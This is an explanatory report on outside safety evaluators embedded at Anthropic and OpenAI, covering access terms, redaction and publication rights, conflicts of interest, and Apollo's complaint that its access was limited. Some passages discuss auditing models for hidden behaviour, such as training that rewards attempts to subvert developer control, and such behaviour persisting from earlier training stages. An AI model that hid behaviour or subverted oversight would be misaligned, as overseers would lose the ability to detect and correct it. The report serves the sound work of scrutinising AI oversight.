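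According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR sees much more than an outside tester would, but it can't see the model's architecture, so it doesn't have full white-box access. An auditor who doesn't know the architecture can't repeat a training run or trace a computation through the layers.

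Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess.

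On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires. These materials make up a large part of a training record, and no amount of compute could recover as much from the weights.

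Each evaluator's terms are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of them. METR may sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read its outputs and monitoring records. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo, whose work is closest to an audit for hidden behaviour, will examine whether training rewarded attempts to subvert the developer's control and whether the company would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Six people will do this over four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) adds that they can query intermediate checkpoints and see reinforcement learning results, with rewards and any available reasoning.

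Apollo and METR, the two assessors who will look for and report misaligned behaviour, can query checkpoints, but the published terms don't explicitly give them access to the internals. Only Goodfire is described as working on them. Querying intermediate checkpoints is still valuable because it may show when a behaviour first appeared.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that a truly independent investigation would not give the company this much control. Mowshowitz thinks better of the choice of assessors and the work itself, but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. Apollo is allowed to publicly describe the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn which questions it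 could not examine.

By 4 December, Apollo was complaining about those limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Because training builds on earlier stages, an assessor who examines only one part could find no fault there while the model carries hidden behaviour from an earlier stage. Proofs of training that certify a single fine-tuning step have the same limitation.
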